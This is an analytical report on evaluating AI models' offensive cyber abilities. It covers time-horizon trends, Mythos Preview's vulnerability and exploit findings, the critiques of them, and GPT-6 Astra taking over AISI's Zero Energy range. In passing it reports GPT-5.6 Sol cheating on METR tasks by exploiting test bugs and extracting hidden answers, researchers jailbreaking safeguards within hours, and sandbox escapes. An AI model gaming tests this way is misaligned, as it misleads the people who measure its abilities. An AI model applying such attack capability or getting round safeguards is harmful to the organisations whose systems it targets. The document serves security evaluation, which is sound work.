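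Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to attack skills. Its founder, Sean Peters, first tried this in June 2025 with five existing benchmarks, giving each model only one attempt at each task. Peters (2025) reported a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the time. The full study, by Peters and colleagues, covered seven benchmarks and models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of early 2026. Ten professional security practitioners helped calibrate the time estimates for 291 tasks.

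In his newsletter *Import AI 452*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quoted the study's main results, a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Two of the newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

| Estimate | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
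|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | attack skills | up to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | narrow cyber suite | up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | narrow cyber suite | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | attack skills | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | attack skills | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
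| METR's data, recalculated by AISI | software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Using the same method, Lyptus found a much slower rate over the whole period than over the last two years. A single exponential curve therefore fits the whole period poorly, and anyone quoting a doubling time should say which years it covers.

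The studies agree more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. Peters' best models had a horizon of six minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus' best had one of 3.2 hours about eight months later. If these results formed a single series, the horizon would have doubled five times in eight months, or once every seven weeks, which is far faster than either study found. The gap between the two horizons must come largely from the tasks and the way each study ran the models. A horizon of "three hours" therefore means little without the name of the test, but several tests suggest that horizons have recently doubled every four to six months.

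This agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent. They tested many of the same models, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

### How much the estimate depends on its ingredients

AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single unusual model was responsible for the trend before Mythos. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the faster rate and about 85 minutes at the slower one.

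However, the check can't detect an error that affects every model, and the human timings could introduce one. If AISI had overestimated the length of all its tasks by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. Errors concentrated in the long tasks are a bigger problem because they distort the doubling time. Suppose experts guess that a set of tasks takes eight hours when it really takes four. A model that improves from one-hour tasks to these would seem to have doubled its horizon three times when it had doubled it only twice. If that took 14 months, the apparent doubling time would be 4.7 months and the true one seven.

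Human timings are scarce for long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. METR (2026) reported in January that it had 31 tasks that long but had measured human times for only 5. Paying several specialists to spend a day or more on a test is expensive, and some of them will fail to finish.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens also affects the results. AISI keeps it so that models remain comparable and because, without it, the strongest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But attackers don't have to observe the limit. In Lyptus' tests, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus measured, new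 models would take about ten months to produce the same gain.

AISI acknowledges that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed token limit probably lowers the measured growth rate as well as the horizons themselves.

For the same reason, the trend is a bad guide to when a long attack first becomes possible. Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours, AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, takes just over six doublings. At 4.7 months each, models would reach an 80% success rate on 20-hour tasks in early 2028. Mythos Preview first finished the range in April 2026, almost two years earlier. This is compatible with the trend, because the range allowed 40 times as many tokens and Mythos succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

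Mythos' results within the 2.5-million-token limit are a little puzzling. AISI's work on token budgets suggested that an agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of expert work, so 2.5 million should not be enough for tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Either Mythos needs far fewer tokens than earlier models, or some of those tasks are shorter than the experts thought. More timings of people doing the tasks would help to decide between these explanations.

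### Is a doubling always the same size?

The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. Longer tasks were generally harder for models, and the straight line was close to correct over most of the range. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely increased with task length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

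AISI's February trend may lie mostly within that flat region. If Sonnet 4.5's result of 16 minutes was close to the fitted curve, the best models would have gone from tasks of about 4 minutes in late 2024 to tasks of about 30 minutes in February 2026. If AISI's tasks behaved like METR's, a modest improvement in ability could have produced the whole rise, and progress should have slowed once the models reached longer tasks.

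Instead, the next two models in AISI's tests did far better on the longest tasks than the trend implied. This makes it unlikely that the fast growth came only from easy doublings, though it doesn't prove that difficulty rises evenly with task length in AISI's suite, which has different tasks from METR's. The statisticians' diagnostic could be run on AISI's data too, and would be particularly useful for any new set of longer tasks, since the relationship found so far may not hold for them.

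The time a task takes people can also be a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which the time people needed for video-understanding tasks poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. Security tasks could have a milder version of this problem. An expert may spend hours on tedious searching that a model does in minutes, but may immediately recognize a useless lead that a model keeps pursuing.

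### When models outgrow the tasks

Calculating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that it fails, to show where success starts to fall. If the model solves nearly everything, the results show only that its horizon is long. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an estimated 12 hours, so the suite was close to saturated by May 2026. Once AISI removed the token limit, GPT-5.5 solved even the one long task it had struggled with on every attempt.

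Six solved tasks are also a small sample. Suppose a model could reliably solve 80% of all possible eight-hour security tasks and none of the rest. It would still solve all six tasks in a random selection about a quarter of the time. A model that could solve 99% of them would do so 94% of the time. A perfect score on six tasks is therefore not enough to distinguish the two models, though the difference would matter a lot in real attacks.

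METR ran into the same problem with software. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

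By the next attempt, the estimate was of little use because it depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, such as extracting the hidden answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

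METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from a decision about scoring. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that is about 19 months of progress. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is sensible, but it means METR used the trend to help interpret a measurement that was supposed to test it.

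Testers have responded in two ways. One is to report success rates, which are simpler. In July, AISI used them to compare models that anyone can download with the best private ones on the narrow suite, which has four levels of difficulty. Success rates avoid the false precision of estimating a horizon beyond the longest task, but they also stop distinguishing between models once the models solve nearly every task.

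The other response is to write harder tasks. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an updated analysis whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The analysis includes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

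Models are improving fastest at tasks whose results a program can check, and most hacking tasks are like this. Weak judgement may matter more in a long intrusion than in a short task, because the attacker has to choose which leads to follow and avoid attracting attention. A doubling time based on self-contained tasks doesn't measure how quickly models are improving at these skills.

AISI announced in May that it was building tougher tests, including new ranges and ranges with active defences. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built so far.

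## Can models find and exploit flaws that nobody knew about?

The designers of a cyber range know its weaknesses because they put them there, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software. When a model searches real software for zero-days, finding a flaw, showing that an attacker could exploit it, and using it in an attack are three different achievements.

Suppose Marlow's online shop runs on a free program that thousands of other companies use. A model reads the program's code and notices that certain orders make it crash. The model has found a flaw, but many such flaws are only a nuisance. To exploit this one, someone has to control what the program does as it fails and get past the protections built into modern systems, often by combining several flaws. A working exploit may get the attacker onto the machine that runs the shop, but that is only one step in an attack. The exploit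 also won't work if Marlow has already installed a version of the program that fixes the flaw.

Defenders often need only to know about a flaw. If the program's developers hear of it first, a single repair protects every company that installs it. Nobody has to write an exploit, although one can help show which flaws are urgent. Companies remain at risk until they update, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a published repair "a roadmap to the bug" because attackers can study what it changed. Exploits are more useful to attackers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete chains.

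### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Carlini and colleagues' post describes about a month of tests at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to look for a flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy screen out trivial or mistaken reports.

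Anthropic reported thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest it described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. Developers have since fixed both. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

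Mythos Preview's results differed more sharply from earlier models' on exploits. In a test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date targets, which neither of the earlier models had done.

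The model also had clear limits. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most servers, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them that way. It did write Linux exploits that give an ordinary user complete control of a machine, which would help an intruder already inside Marlow's network but wouldn't get anyone in. For FreeBSD, another operating system, the model wrote an exploit that worked from outside, using a 17-year-old flaw that the usual protections happened not to cover.

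Carlini and colleagues report that most of the flaws were errors in how a program uses memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. They also report that contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its hash, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. The hash doesn't show that the report describes a serious flaw.

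### Project Glasswing and the backlog

Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The programme was meant to let defenders repair important software before other AI developers had similar models.

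Anthropic later widened access, adding about 150 organisations in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. In November it released Mythos 5.2 and reported that it was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

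In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic published results from more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the confirmed flaws, so the 89% agreement reported in April looks optimistic.

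By Anthropic's estimate, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, found the low number of repairs "weird" and suspected "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Developers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, which explains the delay in releasing details. Meanwhile, outsiders could examine only a small selection of examples and couldn't tell how typical they were.

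The backlog remained in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic, of which 217 were labeled "fixed". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own figures of 5,087 flaws and 629 confirmed repairs. The totals differ so much that they probably count different things, and VulnCheck's may include many findings that no person has reviewed.

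VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws in the public catalogue that it attributed to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. It could also mean that the project was working, because it aims to repair flaws before attackers use them.

### "Primarily marketing"

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these announcements. Calling a model too dangerous to release attracts a lot of attention, and Glasswing members pay to use the model once their free credits run out.

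The best-known complaint came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a scan with Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing".

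Stenberg considers AI tools much better than traditional code scanners at finding flaws. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. His complaint was that Mythos did not seem much better than those tools. He acknowledged that curl was only one project and that the earlier tools had found the easier bugs.

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, whose author has worked as a penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses), replies that curl is a poor test because experts have examined it thoroughly and it does relatively little. Firefox is far more complex, and in one version Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped find in an earlier version.

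However, curl had more flaws left than this reply suggests. In August, Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's tool could find any more. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE found six within days. Stenberg (2026) then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that October's release would fix 22, one of them high severity. Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the May scan, but probably not all. A company should therefore not treat a model's failure to find flaws as evidence that its software is safe.

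The opposite error, reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, is also common. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Most of the reports described real defects, but the service greatly overstated how many were security problems.

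Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, raised a different doubt, that Mythos may have remembered old bugs from its training data instead of discovering them. The concern is fair for known flaws, and Anthropic noticed the model citing published accounts of a few. But it does not convincingly explain the zero-days. Although the OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old, the model could not have read a report about it if nobody had yet discovered it.

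### Small models and the haystack

AISLE's main argument was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes showing eight models the part of FreeBSD's code that contained the 17-year-old flaw. All eight found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model fully worked it out. Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's advantage comes from the software and expertise that direct the search. AISLE sells such a system, and Schneier, who cited its study when he called Mythos marketing hype, advises the company.

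Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search itself. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared it to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged this limitation in the original article and then added a test showing why it matters. AISLE gave six models the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 trials with the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 with the repaired code.

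This error rate would be a serious problem in a large search. Suppose one in every hundred sections of a program contains a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed section and two-thirds of the sound ones. It would flag 67 sections, and only one would have a serious flaw. The models might do better on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw than the repaired version does. Someone would still have to sort the real findings from the false ones. A model that can write exploits does part of that work, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real.

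Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried to reproduce Anthropic's conditions more closely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and most failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models and software that narrowed their search, but did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw this way.

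Cheap models can evidently do much of this work when experts build a good system around them. But Mythos Preview needed only a simple set-up, which matters more for attackers who lack that expertise. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

### How big was the step?

The research group Epoch AI assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos,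 or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But spending on finding them had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Stenberg's scepticism about finding flaws is reasonable on this evidence, but it doesn't extend to exploits, which the curl scan hardly tested.

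Figures from Palo Alto Networks are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Anthropic, one of the company's releases this spring contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. It sells security products and belongs to Glasswing, so it benefits from interest in AI security, although few companies like to announce flaws in their own products. It also used OpenAI's models, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase was due to Mythos.

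Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that Forescout, another security company, ran a similar test in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 55% of 50 models failed basic tasks in finding flaws, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every model completed the basic tasks, half wrote a simple exploit on their own, and Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also wrote a harder one. Part of the improvement came from Forescout's switch from a chat window to agents with tools. Forescout also stands to gain from alarming results, since it sells products that monitor the devices on a network.

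Mythos Preview was a large step, but models had already been getting better at writing exploits quickly for months. Forescout's result shows that weaker models could already write some exploits. Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best models' success rate on its hardest private tasks, some of which require chaining several flaws, rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

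### GPT-6 Astra on real targets

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of the 226 challenges in a test called FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular used the test in an assessment it worked on with OpenAI. The challenges involve current, real software and devices. Each gives the model a security goal that testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the goal. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

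| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The challenges at all four FrontierCyber levels require the same kind of achievement and differ only in how difficult Irregular predicted they would be. Those predictions were not very accurate. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra's rise from 17% to 39% on the Hard level is therefore weaker evidence about difficult targets than the label suggests. The Elite level does seem to be harder than the others, since neither model solved any of its challenges.

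Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile devices. In one case, Irregular had switched off a browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape.

CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing whether a model can use flaws in an attack, because it involves multi-stage operations. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, had scored 37%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the results from different developers are comparable, so Sol was roughly level with Mythos Preview, and Astra scored about twice as high.

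Astra's improvement over Sol did not extend to avoiding detection. It scored 52% on Irregular's separate tasks for that skill, against Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

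## Can models break into a hardened network?

In September, Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that this model and its successor had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Owners harden a network by closing off the easy routes in, for example by installing updates, giving each account only the permissions it needs and adding software that blocks suspicious activity. A network with these protections can still contain a mistake in how its parts fit together. Irregular's hardest challenges involved real software and devices, where an attacker may have to find a flaw that the product's makers missed.

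### A network without a planted route

The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

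The network follows many common defensive practices. Its designers used threat modelling, listing who might attack and how before deciding on the defences. Experts then looked for weaknesses in the plan. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI, aims to test whether models can find and exploit a way through such a network when nobody has planted one, according to its abstract.

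The Last Ones has deliberate weaknesses, so a model that failed there had certainly missed something. Zero Energy has no planned attack route, and there might have been nothing for a failing model to find. Success on Zero Energy is more impressive because the model must have found weaknesses that the builders and reviewers had overlooked.

SpecterOps has a commercial tie to OpenAI, which developed the models that AISI tested. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer customers OpenAI's security models. SpecterOps therefore benefits if those models look powerful. But there is no sign that this affected the range, which an older OpenAI model failed to beat, and AISI ran the tests itself.

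### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but a fault in the test's infrastructure cut it short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would hardly change the overall result.

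Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, but it doesn't show exactly how reliable. A model with a true success rate of 80% would have only a 7% chance of this result, but one with a rate of 90% would have a 28% chance, so the test can't distinguish 90% from 99%.

Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. Its median cost of $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human expert's work at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of this length wouldn't fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once, which an attacker could also do.

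Unlike the Astra models, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, Sol had scored about the same as Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. The best models of April would therefore probably have failed on Zero Energy too, although AISI hasn't yet tested any other developer's models on it.

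A test that one model always fails and the next always passes is a poor measure of how much they differ in ability. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. The times and costs are still useful because they can distinguish between two models that both succeed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor.

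AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Research instead of known techniques

AISI reported that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research" and that it had not seen this in its ranges before.

In ordinary hacking, an intruder who recognises an outdated program on one of Marlow's servers can look up its published flaws and run a tool that somebody else wrote. This takes skill, but the intruder is applying existing knowledge. If Marlow has updated everything and none of the published methods works, the intruder has to study how the systems behave, guess where they might fail, and design an experiment to check. If no tool exists for the experiment, the intruder has to write one. Most guesses will be wrong, and the intruder has to use what each failure reveals to plan the next attempt.

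According to AISI, the Astra models worked in roughly this second way. They treated the range as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

Much of ordinary defence consists of removing known weaknesses, so a company that installs every update is well protected against an attacker who depends on published flaws, but less so against one who can find a new way in. Until recently, few attackers had the skill and patience to do this, and those who did had to choose their targets carefully. A model that does it for a few hundred dollars could make such attacks worthwhile against much less valuable targets.

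Mythos Preview had already searched source code for unknown flaws in April and tested its suspicions by running the programs. The advance in Zero Energy was that models did such research as part of an attack on a whole network. AISI's earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses, so models had less need to do this research there. Sol also faced the Zero Energy network and failed, which suggests that the Astra models' success reflects a gain in ability as well as a different kind of test.

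### Five hours against five months

Some coverage compared the length of the attack with the time it took to build the range. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, opened by contrasting five months of work on the protected network with the AI's five hours of testing. Constantin's article put the same two figures in its headline and summary.

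The comparison is misleading because building a network and attacking it are different jobs, and the time people need to build one doesn't show how fast they could attack it. A fair comparison would time human experts attacking the same network from the same starting point. Five hours was also GPT-6.2 Astra's best result. Its median was almost three times as long, and GPT-6 Astra's was eight times as long.

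The five months do matter for AISI's own work. Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. If testers need five months to build a range and developers release a much better model every two or three months, they have to design the range for models that don't exist yet.

### A head start inside the network

A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network.

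This made the task easier, perhaps by a lot. Getting in from outside is a separate stage, and a well-designed network exposes as little as possible to the internet. The Astra models may have been able to do that too, but the test provides no evidence that they could. Strictly speaking, they took over a hardened network from inside rather than breaking into one. The Last Ones has the same limitation, although AISI chose it deliberately.

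The mistake also complicates the claim that Zero Energy had no planted route. The extra access was a weakness the designers did not know about, not a clue planted for the models, but it may have opened routes that the intended design would have closed.

The result still matters for two reasons. Attackers can often get a first foothold without great technical skill, for example by buying a stolen password or deceiving an employee, so security teams commonly plan for an intruder who is already inside. Real companies also make mistakes when they set up their networks. AISI, a specialist firm and the NCSC overlooked one in a network they had designed to be secure, so Marlow has probably overlooked several.

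AISI says that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which covers novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. For a full end-to-end attack, though, a model would also have to break into the network. AISI plans to test this directly in the next version of Zero Energy, which will have separate starting points outside the network and at a foothold inside it. If a model does much worse from outside, the difference will show how much starting inside helped.

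### No internet, no cloud and no staff

The models had no internet access during the test. This probably made their task harder, since a real attacker can look up documentation, read about recently published flaws and download tools. It may also explain some of the toolmaking that impressed AISI, because a model that can't download a tool has to write one or repair one it already has.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems (computers and storage rented from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft). It is hard to say whether these differences helped the models. A larger network has more machines that someone may have forgotten to update, and a carelessly configured cloud system can give an intruder another way in. But a larger network also takes longer to explore. The agents in the Fudan University benchmark wasted much of their time on machines with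 nothing to exploit, and they could waste far more in a company with thousands of machines.

The lack of real users in Zero Energy has similarly mixed effects. Employees help an attacker by reusing passwords, leaving sensitive files in shared folders and opening attachments they shouldn't, and their ordinary activity makes an intruder harder to spot. But an employee may also notice that a file has disappeared or that somebody has logged in to their account at midnight, and call the IT department.

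### What the missing safeguards change

AISI wanted to measure what the models can do, so it tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could do with the released versions.

According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk security help. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security professionals and monitors how they use it.

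Safeguards may work better against an operation like this than against a single question. Over 15 hours, an agent sends many requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account even if its monitoring system recognises only some of them as an attack. An attacker can split the work between accounts, but then has to manage several agents that each have only part of the plan.

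However, this protection depends on the safeguards withstanding deliberate attempts to bypass them, and AISI's researchers had bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours. The Zero Energy results therefore indicate roughly what an attacker could do with a successful jailbreak or a stolen account that has fewer restrictions.

### Why the result is a floor

AISI says that people should read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which suggests that the models are more capable than the test showed. It also accepts that the test was not a live break-in, which suggests that the test was easier than reality. These statements are compatible because the first is about the models' capabilities and the second is about the test's difficulty.

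The result is a lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's ability. The model solved the range in every run, so the test never found the point at which it begins to fail, and it would probably succeed on somewhat harder networks of the same kind. AISI also tested it for only four days and without internet access, and earlier models often did better once testers had learned how to use them well. AISI believes that the models' capabilities go further than its results show.

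Unlike a live target, Zero Energy had no defenders. The result supports the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over more difficult networks if they, too, had no defenders. It is only weak evidence about networks where people respond to the attack, and it doesn't support a success rate of 100%, or any other particular rate, on them.

The result is a fairly direct warning to companies that rely only on automated defences, because the test included such defences and the models overcame or bypassed them. A company that also has a good security team still has reason to worry, but much depends on whether the team would notice the attack in time. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the NCSC responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

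### Would anyone notice?

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Automated controls follow rules and may block a suspicious file or refuse a connection. A security team can also see that a blocked file, a failed login and an unusual connection belong to the same attack, and then disconnect a machine or change passwords before the intruder gets further. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

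This limit probably inflates the models' results more than any other. As in The Last Ones, a failed attempt had very little consequence for them, and research by experiment involves many failures. Some of the research, such as studying a copied program on the attacker's own machine, may leave no trace, but experiments on the victim's systems often leave one.

The available evidence suggests that models are relatively weak at avoiding detection. In March 2026 the NCSC described their activity as noisy, meaning that defenders could easily notice it. That assessment predates Mythos Preview and the Astra models. Tests may also understate how well a model can avoid detection if it isn't told to do so and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

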